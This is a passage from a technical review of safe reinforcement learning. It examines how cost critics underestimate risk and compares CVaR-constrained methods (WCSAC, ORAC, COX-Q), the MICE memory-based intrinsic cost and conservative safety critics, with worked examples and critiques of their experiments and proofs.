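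The simplification holds only when the mean estimate equals its targets. The original formula subtracts the square of the current mean estimate. If that estimate is 2.0 and its targets are 2.5, the variance target is 2.5² − 2.0² = 2.25 too high. If the estimate is 3.0, the variance target is 2.75 too low and may be negative, so a program has to replace negative values with zero.

### Worst-Case SAC

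Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), puts the budget on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If the costs follow a normal distribution, then

CVaR_α = Q_c + φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α · √V_c

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already calculated CVaR from a learned distribution of reward in closed form. It also made α an input to the actor and the critic, so that one trained agent could run at several levels of caution.

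For an action with a mean cost of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives:

| α | Standard deviations added | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 2.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 3.198 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 4.155 |

With a discounted budget of 2.5, the action is acceptable only at α = 1, where WCSAC is the same as SAC-Lagrangian. At lower values of α, the actor maximises Q_r − λ · CVaR_α, and λ rises when CVaR_α exceeds the budget.

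The meaning of α varies between papers. Some formulas average the worst fraction α of outcomes, others average the worst 1 − α, and a few papers contain both. The two conventions are equivalent at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.05 the first averages the worst 5% of outcomes and the second averages the worst 95%.

WCSAC updates λ from the average CVaR over states in the replay buffer, which can understate the risk WCSAC is meant to limit. Suppose a tenth of episodes will cost 20 and the rest nothing, and the robot can tell after one step which kind it is in. At the start of an episode, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20. After the first step, CVaR is 20 in a tenth of states and 0 in the others, so the average over the buffer is only about 2.

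Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that had to reach a fixed goal while avoiding a fixed hazard, with a budget of 15 per episode. They trained each method three times and ran 300 test episodes.

| Method | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring cost | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
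| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the cost budget on average, but nearly all its cost came from a tenth of the episodes. WCSAC with α = 0.1 brought the cost of the worst tenth of episodes under 15, but earned the least reward.

The constraint alone can't account for WCSAC's caution at α = 0.9. Costs are never negative, so a policy whose worst 90% of episodes average exactly 15 must average at least 13.5 overall, but WCSAC averaged 4.2.

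### Quantiles in place of a bell curve

The assumption that costs are normally distributed may be part of the reason. If costs are like SAC-Lagrangian's in the table, with 141.8 in a tenth of episodes and none in the rest, the mean is 14.2 and the standard deviation is 42.5. The formula then gives a CVaR of 22.5 at α = 0.9, where the true value is 15.8, and 88.8 at α = 0.1, where the true value is 141.8. With rare, large costs, the formula therefore makes the agent too cautious when risk aversion is mild and not cautious enough when it is strong.

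Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, tested the strong case with a simple spy game. The spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission, and riskier missions bring more information (the reward) and leave more traces (the cost). In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to normal. In the other, spies who have learned too little after five missions retire early, which splits the costs into a low group and a high group. With α = 0.1, the normal critic met its CVaR limit in the first version but broke it in the second. In the second, it was safe only for α of 0.7 and above.

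Their alternative is a critic that predicts quantiles. To learn the 0.9 quantile, training pushes the estimate up with weight 0.9 when a target lies above it and down with weight 0.1 when a target lies below it. The pushes balance when nine in ten targets lie below the estimate. Each target is the observed cost plus a discounted quantile from the next step, so the critic learns a whole distribution in the same way as an ordinary critic learns an average. CVaR is then the average of the highest quantiles. If ten equally likely quantiles are

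0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6

the mean is 2.0 and CVaR at α = 0.2 is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5.

The quantile critic stayed within its limit at every α in both versions of the game, though it was further below it as α decreased. It did less well in robot navigation. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that WCSAC with this critic, given a CVaR limit of 10 at α = 0.5, reached 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1.

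One possible cause is the loss function. Programs usually replace the quantile loss with a Huber loss, which makes the gradient proportional to the error when the error is small. Yang and colleagues warn that this may bias the distribution. For the high quantiles that CVaR uses, the bias is typically downwards. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the Huber threshold is 1, the estimate for the 0.9 quantile settles at 0.75 instead of 0.9.

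The navigation results improved to 9.0 and 13.0 with a different way of calculating CVaR:

CVaR_α = min over β of ( β + E[max(0, C − β)]/α )

where C is the random future cost. For the ten quantiles above with α = 0.2, choosing β = 5 gives 5 + 0.1/0.2 = 5.5. Once β is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average, which is easier to optimise, and a separate update searches for the best β.

### Bad luck and bad estimates

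WCSAC and the upper confidence bound both add a multiple of a standard deviation to a mean. The bound's standard deviation measures disagreement between critics, which shrinks with more data, whereas WCSAC's measures the variation in cost from one run to the next, called aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the critic is perfect. Li and colleagues list WCSAC among the methods that counter underestimation, but it does so only as a side effect.

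The following cases all use α = 0.5 and a budget of 2.5, and assume that the designer cares only about the average cost.

| Critic and costs | True average | Estimated average | Standard deviation | Estimated CVaR | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critic, random costs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.80 | Rises needlessly |
| Underestimate, no randomness | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.00 | Falls when it should rise |
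| Underestimate, random costs | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.80 | Rises, as it should |

In the last row, the margin for bad luck happens to be large enough to cover the critic's error. But the size of the margin does not depend on the size of the error, and there is almost no margin where costs hardly vary.

A designer who cares about bad episodes still needs an accurate critic. If the critic underestimates the mean cost by 1, its CVaR estimate will also be 1 too low, so an agent that updates λ from that estimate will settle at a true CVaR of 3.5 when the limit is 2.5.

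Constraining CVaR can worsen the underestimation, because the actor also favours actions whose standard deviation the critic underestimates. In the earlier example of five equally good actions, errors in the mean have a standard deviation of 2 and selection lowers the estimate by 2.33. If the critic's estimates of the standard deviation also have independent errors of size 1, then at α = 0.1 the combined error is √(2² + 1.755²) = 2.66, and selection lowers the estimated CVaR by 3.09.

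Fewer violations are therefore weak evidence that a method has corrected its critic. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) notes that two methods with CVaR constraints, one of them WCSAC, violated constraints less often than methods that constrain the average, but a risk-averse agent would do that even with an exact critic. Measuring the bias of the mean separately shows whether the critic has been corrected. A designer who only has to meet a budget on average can then correct the mean and leave α at 1.

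Some methods reduce the bias in the risk estimate itself. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim et al., 2023) forms the target distribution with TD(λ), which mixes in costs observed over several steps and so relies less on the critic's own estimates. This λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the multiplier. Kim et al. report 1.78 times fewer constraint violations than competing methods on tasks with a single constraint.

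*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) keeps a quantile critic for the actor but updates the multiplier from the measured CVaR of whole-episode costs, so a constant bias in the critic no longer affects the multiplier. The CVaR estimate is noisy, because at α = 0.1 only one episode in ten contributes to it. The algorithm had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 tasks and reduced cost by 19–63% on the velocity tasks. Lower cost is an improvement only if the method being compared was over budget or if reward does not fall.

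### Dropping the lowest quantiles

Designers can also use quantile critics to correct bias. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced TQC, a method for reward. It trains several quantile critics, pools and sorts their predictions for the next step, and leaves the highest ones out of the target. Because the pool contains many values, designers can adjust the correction more finely than by taking the smaller of two estimates.

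When estimating cost, the program has to drop the lowest values. If the ten numbers above are the pooled quantiles, dropping the two lowest raises the mean from 2.0 to 20/8 = 2.5. Unmodified reward code would drop the two highest instead, lowering the mean to 9/8 ≈ 1.13.

Truncation relies on the spread of the pool, which combines disagreement between critics with real variation in cost. If every critic is exact, dropping the lowest fifth of the values gives CVaR at α = 0.8, so the method corrects for random variation in cost as if it were estimation error. If all the critics make the same error about a cost that never varies, the pooled values are identical, and dropping some of them does not change the estimate.

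The effect of truncation accumulates, like that of any correction in the target. On velocity tasks, Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q, pools 25 quantiles from each of five cost critics and drops the lowest 5 of the 125. For normally distributed values, this raises the mean by 0.09 standard deviations. If the pool's standard deviation stays at 0.1, each target rises by about 0.009, and with γ = 0.99 the final estimate rises by about 0.9.

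*Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that TQC is sensitive to the number of values it drops and that the best number differs between environments.

### ORAC and the route not taken

Risk aversion can stop an agent from finding a safe policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20.

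SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs, as it should when only the average cost counts. WCSAC with α = 0.05 should have taken the long route, but did so in only six of ten runs. With a guard in 10% of episodes, it took the long route in three. In the failed runs shown, it took neither route. The paper's explanation is that the agent overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too little to correct the estimate.

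The paper's own algorithm, ORAC, trains the same kind of risk-averse policy but collects data with a different one. At each step it works as follows:

1. For reward, it takes the mean of two critics plus β_R standard deviations.
2. For cost, it takes each quantile's mean across the cost critics minus β_C standard deviations, and calculates CVaR from these lowered quantiles.
3. It adjusts the multiplier to λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − lowered CVaR)).
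4. It shifts the policy's average action in the direction that most increases the raised reward minus λ̄ times the lowered CVaR, and then adds the policy's usual random variation.

The shift shrinks to zero during training. With this exploration, the agent found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one.

Exploring in this way leads the robot towards actions whose costs the critics underestimate. Suppose a familiar action has a true cost of 2.0, and the critics estimate it correctly with a standard deviation of 0.1. An unfamiliar action has a true cost of 4.0, a mean estimate of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With β_C = 1, the lowered estimates are 1.9 and 1.5, so the robot tries the unfamiliar action and incurs a cost of 4.0. A low estimate also reduces λ̄. If λ = 1, d = 2.5 and the lowered CVaR is 1.9, then λ̄ is 0.4. A further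 underestimate of 0.4 brings λ̄ to zero, and cost then no longer influences the shift.

The data ORAC collects can correct the estimate, so the method suits a simulator. According to the paper, ORAC aims for a safe final policy but does not guarantee safe exploration.

On two navigation tasks with a CVaR limit of 10 per episode and α = 0.5, the average results over ten training runs were:

| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst half |
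|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are small compared with the variation between runs. On PointButton1, for example, the rewards had standard deviations of about 3. SAC-Lagrangian was trying to keep its average cost within 10, but the average went far over that limit. WCSAC's much lower cost must therefore come partly from offsetting whatever caused that excess and partly from guarding against bad luck, and the table can't separate the two effects.

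ORAC's success on PointButton1 also depended on its settings. The paper tested two other values of β_C and two of β_R, with four training runs for each value. ORAC broke the limit at all four values, with CVaR between 10.3 and 14.3.

Risk aversion reduced reward more in a simulation of a building's heating and electricity, where power cuts are the rare event. The cost limit was 720 per month and α was 0.05. SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of −606 with an average cost of 773, slightly over the limit. WCSAC earned −1,418 and ORAC −1,299, and both had an average cost of about 700 in the worst 5% of months. ORAC thus recovered about 15% of the reward WCSAC lost relative to SAC-Lagrangian.

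### COX-Q: putting limits on exploration

COX-Q also explores towards high reward and low cost, but limits the direction and length of the shift. When the estimated cost is within budget, it follows the reward estimate alone. The paper's pseudo-code subtracts the cost term in this case too, so anyone implementing it has to choose between the two versions. When the estimated cost is over budget, COX-Q starts from the usual reward minus λ times cost and removes any part that would lower the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost.

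For instance, suppose that each unit of speed adds 1 to both the reward and the cost, while each unit of turning adds 1 to the cost only. With λ = 0.2, the combined direction is 0.8 units faster and 0.2 units less turning, which would raise the cost by 0.6. COX-Q changes the direction to 0.5 units faster and 0.5 units less turning, which raises the reward and leaves the cost unchanged. This assumes that the policy varies both actions equally.

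The length of the shift depends on how much budget is left. For example, if the budget is 2.5, the mean estimate is 2.1, and the cost rises by 0.8 per unit of shift, COX-Q shifts by at most 0.5. If the estimate is already over budget and the shift would raise it, COX-Q does not shift. During training, it also reduces the maximum shift when recently measured costs exceed the budget.

These limits depend on the cost critic. If the true cost in the example is 3.1, the robot should not shift at all in that direction, but the low estimate still allows a shift of 0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not control costs well during training when the critics are unreliable, especially early on. Only the adjustment based on measured costs does not depend on the critic's bias.

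On four velocity tasks, COX-Q kept its training cost near the limit, while its test cost quickly fell to almost zero. The paper gives the limit as 5 per episode in the main text and 25 in the appendix. Li and colleagues count the low test cost as a strength, but if the limit was 25, most of the budget went unused, and the truncated targets are a likely reason. When they removed the exploration method and kept the quantile critics, the reward was still higher than with competing methods, so the critics contributed most of the gain. The exploration method mainly affected training cost.

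For the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues turned truncation off because dropping values from the pool can suppress learning when rewards and costs are rare. They still pooled the quantiles, and updated the actor and λ with a cautious estimate based on CVaR. On all five tasks, the cost estimate was too low early in training, as already described, but its bias then converged to zero. The other off-policy methods either overestimated the cost or fluctuated.

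Truncation can't have removed that bias, because COX-Q did not use truncation in these tasks. Li and colleagues credit the pooled quantiles. The cautious estimate may also have helped indirectly, by changing which policies the agent learned. The bias curves cover only navigation, not the velocity tasks, which are the only ones where COX-Q drops low quantiles of cost.

Pooling has a drawback for exploration. All the critics learn from the same pooled target, so they become more alike, and their disagreement may be too small in situations that were rare in training. Li and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method.

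### The driving experiment

In Li and colleagues' driving experiment, the simulated car had to overtake, turn left across an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. The car earned reward for distance travelled and a bonus of 30 for reaching its goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. Li and colleagues had tried a smaller cost for lesser accidents, but the car then drove off the road to avoid collisions.

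They trained each policy only once, for 512,000 steps, and tested it in 2,000 runs. Each cell lists collisions first, then runs that timed out after 60 seconds.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID control | 331 / 0 | 183 / 0 | 195 / 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 / 2 | 33 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| CAL | 186 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 36 / 17 |
| ORAC variant | 97 / 887 | 18 / 12 | 28 / 86 |
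| COX-Q | 99 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 5 |

The ORAC variant and COX-Q use the same quantile critics and differ only in how they explore. ORAC's 887 timeouts in overtaking therefore come from its exploration or from chance in a single training run, not from a more cautious cost critic. ORAC's exploration also led to more collisions and departures from the road while learning to overtake, with 3,215 against 1,665 for COX-Q and 1,570 for SAC-Lagrangian. In the other two scenarios, ORAC had about two to three times as many accidents during training as COX-Q.

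Both methods with quantile critics had fewer test collisions than SAC-Lagrangian and CAL in every scenario. In overtaking, COX-Q had 99 collisions and SAC-Lagrangian had 194, a gap more than five times its standard error from test sampling. At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 and ORAC had 18, a gap of only about one standard error. Li and colleagues did not test the quantile critics in driving without an exploration method, so we can't credit the critics alone for the lead over SAC-Lagrangian. They again switched off truncation of the cost quantiles, so it did not contribute to that lead.

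The cost limit was 0.01, which at a cost of 10 per accident allows about one accident in 1,000 runs. COX-Q's best result, at the intersection, was 12 collisions and 2 departures from the road in 2,000 runs, or 7 accidents per 1,000.

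## Correcting estimates for rare and high-cost states

When few transitions carry a cost, all the critics in an ensemble can learn the same value near zero for a dangerous state. If 1 transition in 500 carries a cost, a random batch of 256 contains none about 60% of the time, and the critics' outputs usually start near zero. Suppose six critics estimate the future cost of a state at 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, when the true cost is 2.0. An upper confidence bound with k = 0.5 raises the estimate to only 0.06, and reaching 2.0 would require a k of about 98.

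The budget partly determines how rare costs are. If a robot spends 25 of every 1,000 steps in hazards, nearly every batch contains a cost. At 10 steps per 1,000, the budget in Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, about 8% of batches contain no costs. If the only cost comes from a failure that ends 3% of 500-step episodes, about 98% of batches contain no costs.

Batches without costs don't bias a critic in the long run, because costly transitions still appear in the right proportion over many batches. But these cost-free batches slow learning, and meanwhile the estimate stays close to its starting value. Even when most batches contain some cost, few of the costly transitions may resemble a particular danger, such as entering a hazard at speed while turning.

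This would explain why Wu and colleagues' cautious estimate overestimated cost early in training on the hopping robot but not on PointButton2, where costs are rare. It also fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that underestimation limits performance in navigation more than exploration does. On the navigation tasks they compared, their quantile critics performed about equally well with no special exploration, with ORAC's exploration and with COX-Q's. However, the directions that increase reward and reduce cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps on these tasks, so the two exploration methods were nearly the same, and a very different one might still have helped.

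### Replaying costly transitions more often

Li and colleagues suggest two changes to the replay buffer but did not test either. The first, prioritised experience replay, samples a transition more often if the critic's error on it is large. The second, hindsight experience replay, relabels old episodes, for instance by treating the place the robot reached as its goal. A program could relabel costs in a similar way, by treating a spot the robot crossed as if it had contained a hazard.

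A simpler version samples each costly transition ten times as often as each of the others. If 1 transition in 500 has a cost, costly transitions then make up about 2% of a batch instead of 0.2%, and only 0.6% of batches of 256 contain none.

This can make the estimate much too high when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose that steering through a narrow gap has a 2% chance of incurring a cost of 1. If the program replays the costly outcomes ten times as often, the critic learns an immediate cost of

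(10 × 0.02)/(10 × 0.02 + 0.98) ≈ 0.17

instead of 0.02. If the robot faced the same risk at every step, the discounted estimate would be about 17 instead of 2.

There is no such bias if the state and action fully determine the cost and the next state, and the network can tell the states apart. If the network can't tell them apart, replay also changes the estimate they share. In the earlier example, a small hazard with a future cost of 6 was surrounded by floor with a future cost of 1. The shared estimate was 2 because 20% of the data came from the hazard. Replaying the hazard until it supplies half of the data raises the estimate to 3.5, which is closer to the true future cost inside the hazard but further from it outside.

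A program can remove the bias by dividing the weight of each costly transition by ten when it updates the critic. The average update is then the same as without the extra replay, so the critic doesn't learn about hazards faster on average, but its updates vary less from batch to batch. A compromise would be to leave out the weights early in training, when the estimates tend to be too low, and phase them in later. Neither method helps with a hazard that isn't in the buffer.

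### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues leave the data as they are and add an artificial cost near places where the agent has already incurred a real one. They call their method Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE). In each round of training, MICE works as follows:

1. The agent collects episodes with its current policy.
2. The program stores the states that had a cost above zero. To save computation, it first multiplies each state by a random matrix, which shortens the list of sensor readings but roughly preserves the distances between states.
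3. For every state the agent visited, the program finds the ten most similar states in the memory and calculates an intrinsic cost c^I from their similarity.
4. It adds βc^I to the environment's cost, where β is an adjustable factor, and trains the cost critic and the policy with the sum.
5. It limits how far the policy can move in one update, so that the stored states remain relevant to the new policy.

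The intrinsic cost is the square root of the ten similarities added together:

c^I = √( K_1 + K_2 + … + K_10 ), where K_i = 0.001/(distance_i² + 0.001)

If all ten stored states are equally far from the current one, this gives:

| Distance | Each similarity | Intrinsic cost before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The intrinsic cost falls quickly with distance but never reaches zero. An extra 0.1 at every step would add 10 to the discounted estimate, four times the discounted budget of 2.5. Gao and colleagues normalise the intrinsic cost, so the scaling determines whether distant states keep a noticeable extra cost.

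MICE gives the critic more frequent cost signals. After one visit to a hazard, every later step near it carries some cost, even if the robot doesn't enter. Suppose the robot passes close to a hazard for five steps, and βc^I is 0.2 on each. The critic's estimate rises by 0.98 at the first of these steps and by 0.80 at a state 20 steps earlier. The robot can therefore turn away well before it reaches the hazard.

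The memory becomes useful only after the robot has entered a hazard, or one that looks similar. It can also lose hazards it once held. Gao and colleagues argue that the memory prevents the agent from forgetting old dangers and returning to them, but they also store the unsafe states that the previous round's policy visited, so that the memory matches the current policy. If the memory holds only those states, a danger the robot has avoided for several rounds drops out, and the critic has to keep an accurate cost estimate for it without examples from the memory.

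Similarity can also be misleading, because the distance depends on all of the robot's sensor readings. Two states with a hazard directly ahead may count as very different because the goal lies in a different direction in each. A state just outside a hazard resembles one just inside it, so MICE may overestimate the cost of a safe path along the hazard's edge.

### Adjusting the added cost

MICE changes β according to the critic's latest error. If the critic's estimate minus the true value is ε_n at update n, the new factor is

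β′ = max( 0, γⁿ · (β − αε_n/c^I) )

where α is the critic's step size. Suppose β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and c^I = 0.5, and the estimate is 1 too low. Leaving out γⁿ for now, the new factor is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1/0.5 = 0.7, and the cost added at this state rises from 0.25 to 0.35. If the estimate is 1 too high instead, β falls to 0.3 and the added cost to 0.15. Dividing by c^I ensures that the added cost changes by a tenth of the error whatever the intrinsic cost is.

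The factor γⁿ shrinks as training goes on. With γ = 0.99 and the same starting values, one update gives:

| Update n | γⁿ | β after underestimating by 1 | β after overestimating by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 34 | 0.71 | 0.497 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

From update 34 onwards, β falls from 0.5 even though the critic still underestimates the cost by 1. By update 500, the correction has almost vanished. If the program updates β once every 20,000 steps, update 500 comes after 10 million steps. More frequent updates make the correction fade much earlier in training. A designer who expects new dangers late in training could put a lower limit on γⁿ, but would then lose the guarantee that the correction fades.

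The rule also needs the true value, which the agent doesn't know. Gao and colleagues approximate it by summing the discounted costs in episodes sampled with the current policy. Zhang and colleagues' AEC relies on the same feedback and has the same weakness when accidents are rare. β falls after a sample without accidents, even if the estimate is correct, and rises sharply after a sample with one.

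### Tests of MICE

Gao and colleagues built MICE into both CPO and PID Lagrangian. They trained each agent for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a safety budget of 25. In four tasks, a simple robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards or drive around a circle without crossing its boundaries. In four others, simulated bodies had to run under a speed limit. They compared MICE with methods including PID Lagrangian, a projection method called CUP, and Sauté and Simmer, which both add the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations.

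In the navigation tasks, MICE went over budget much less often than the other methods. Its reward was at least similar to theirs, and higher in the goal tasks. In the speed-limit tasks, MICE, Sauté and Simmer all kept their average cost within the limit throughout training, but MICE earned the most reward of the three. In two harder button-pressing tasks, MICE stayed closer to the budget than CPO and earned similar reward.

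These results appear as learning curves without a table of final values, so it's hard to tell how much the extra safety reduced reward. The scale of the costs is also unclear, because Gao and colleagues describe the plotted cost as discounted but compare it with 25, the usual limit for undiscounted cost.

In Gao and colleagues' measurements, MICE produced clearly higher cost estimates than the uncorrected methods, and its average bias approached zero. This is direct evidence that MICE reduces underestimation in these tasks, but the average doesn't show whether the estimates were accurate near hazards.

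In a more demanding test, Gao and colleagues compared MICE with a method that uses the larger estimate from two cost critics, much as TD3 uses the smaller estimate from two reward critics. They combined this method with PID Lagrangian and trained the simple robot and the car to reach goals. The second critic reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues explain that the two critics' errors remained correlated because neural networks adapt slowly. MICE had a smaller bias, kept to the budget better and earned more reward.

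But two critics are a weak version of this correction. In the earlier calculation with twenty similar actions, the larger of two estimates was still 2.12 too low, while the largest of five removed the bias. Gao and colleagues did not test a larger ensemble or an adjustable upper confidence bound. MICE also measured its own error and adjusted β to reduce it, which the two critics did not do, so we can't tell how much of MICE's lead came from its memory.

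The test with fixed constants of 3, 5 and 15, described earlier, doesn't settle this either, because it used neither the memory nor, it seems, the feedback. A fairer test would leave out only one of the two, either by adding the same cost everywhere and adjusting it from the measured error, or by keeping the memory and holding β fixed.

Misranked actions may not be the only reason a constant of 5 caused more violations than a constant of 3. As shown earlier, raising the critic's estimates by a constant lowers the cost that the PID version of MICE predicts for the next policy by the same amount. If the program added the constants to those estimates, the larger constant lowered the predicted cost by 5 instead of 3, which made the agent less cautious. This explanation doesn't apply if the program added the constants to the cost of each step instead.

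Comparing each state with more neighbours made MICE's policy safer but took longer. The computing time grows with the number of stored states times the number of visited states, so a round of 20,000 steps with 25 costs per 1,000 steps requires 10 million comparisons. The random matrix made each comparison faster without reducing reward or safety.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE only with on-policy methods. Li and colleagues expect that it could also work off-policy. But an off-policy agent may change a lot between visiting a state and replaying it, so the designer would have to decide which unsafe states to keep. Noisy cost signals are also a problem because a single false reading puts a safe state in the memory. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold. That would make the memory depend on the critic it is meant to correct, unless the program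 measures the expected cost from episodes.

### How far the proofs apply

Gao and colleagues prove that MICE's estimates converge to the true costs, but the proof assumes a finite problem with a separate table entry for every state and action. It also assumes that the agent tries each action in each state infinitely often. These assumptions don't hold for their robots, which have continuous sensor readings, use neural networks, and learn to stay out of hazards. The proof also treats the true cost as fixed, although that cost changes whenever the policy does.

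In the proof, the factor γⁿ drives the intrinsic cost to zero. After that, MICE is an ordinary cost critic, and the usual convergence argument applies. The theorem therefore shows that the intrinsic cost doesn't prevent convergence under these assumptions, but not that it removes underestimation, since an ordinary critic would converge under them too.

The fading correction also weakens the safety bound mentioned earlier, whose full form is

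d − I + √(2φ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

Here I is again the sum of the added costs, φ limits the size of the policy update, and ε is the largest value, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. An action's advantage is its expected cost minus the old policy's average expected cost in the same state. As β approaches zero, I also approaches zero, and the bound approaches CPO's.

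The last term is also very large, at 1,400ε with Gao and colleagues' settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound excludes no possible value once ε is above about 0.07. The evidence that MICE keeps agents safe therefore comes from the experiments.

### Raising the estimate for unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) raises cost estimates without needing a memory of past accidents. In its tasks, the only cost is 1, charged for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode. The expected total cost therefore equals the probability of failure, and a budget of 0.03 allows failure in up to 3% of episodes.

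Their critic minimises

w · ( E_data[Q_c(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_c(s, a)] ) + ½ · E_data[ (Q_c(s, a) − y)² ]

The last term is the ordinary error relative to the target y. The first term lowers cost estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. The weight w sets the strength of this adjustment. Conservative Q-learning applies a similar term to reward estimates, but with the opposite sign.

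If the critic were a table, setting the derivative to zero would give

Q_c(s, a) = y + w · ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 )

where μ(a|s) is the action's share of the data for that state. Suppose w = 0.05 and a risky turn makes up 10% of the data but 40% of the policy's choices. Its estimate rises by 0.05 × (4 − 1) = 0.15. The alternative makes up 90% of the data and 60% of the policy's choices, so its estimate falls by 0.017. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 0.05. This average can't be negative, but estimates for individual actions can fall.

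Unlike an upper confidence bound, the conservative term works even if the buffer contains no failures and all critics would predict zero cost. It raises the estimate because the action is unfamiliar, whether or not it is dangerous. MICE instead adds cost near known dangers and almost none in unfamiliar places. The conservative term has no effect if the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the data, even if the critic underestimates every action's cost.

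This correction accumulates through the targets, like other corrections in the critic's training. If it raised the average estimate by 0.05 in every state, the final estimate at γ = 0.99 would be 5 too high, although a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the accumulated overestimate within the budget of 0.03, the average rise could be at most 0.0003. A suitable w therefore depends on the discount factor and on how much the policy differs from the data.

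### Screening each action

The agent uses the conservative critic to set λ and update the policy, but also to check actions before it takes them. It samples actions from the policy and looks for one whose estimated failure probability is below

(1 − γ) · (d − failure rate in the previous round)

With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.03 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. A critic would have to be extremely accurate to tell actions apart at this level. If the previous failure rate is above 0.03, the threshold is negative, so no valid probability can pass.

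In practice, the program samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not it passes. This brings back the selection bias that causes underestimation. Suppose all 100 actions have a true failure probability of 0.03, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest estimate will average about 0.005. The real effect is probably smaller because similar actions usually have similar errors, but the conservative term still has to offset it.

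Screening can also prolong excessive caution. If the agent keeps rejecting an action that its policy still proposes, the action appears less often in the data than in the policy's proposals. The conservative term then raises the action's estimated safety cost further, making the agent even less likely to try it. Only a change in the policy or generalisation from similar actions can break the cycle.

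Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the next policy's chance of failure is at most

d + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the policy update, ε again measures the largest average advantage, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average advantage. Because an advantage compares actions within a state, raising all estimates equally leaves Δ at zero and doesn't improve the bound.

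If δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the last term is again 1,400ε, and Δ would have to be 14 times as large as ε to cancel it. Otherwise, unless ε is below about 0.0007, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes passes the threshold, but the program takes the action with the lowest estimate even when none passes.

Another theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designer shrinks the budget in proportion to 1/√t as training proceeds, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training doubles it. This suits a robot that must learn in the real world, where each failure does damage, but the shrinking budget leaves the robot less and less freedom to earn reward.

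### Fewer failures, slower learning

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared the method with an algorithm that ignored failures, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure, a method that used an ensemble of safety critics, and CPO. They set the failure budget at 0.03 and trained each method four times.

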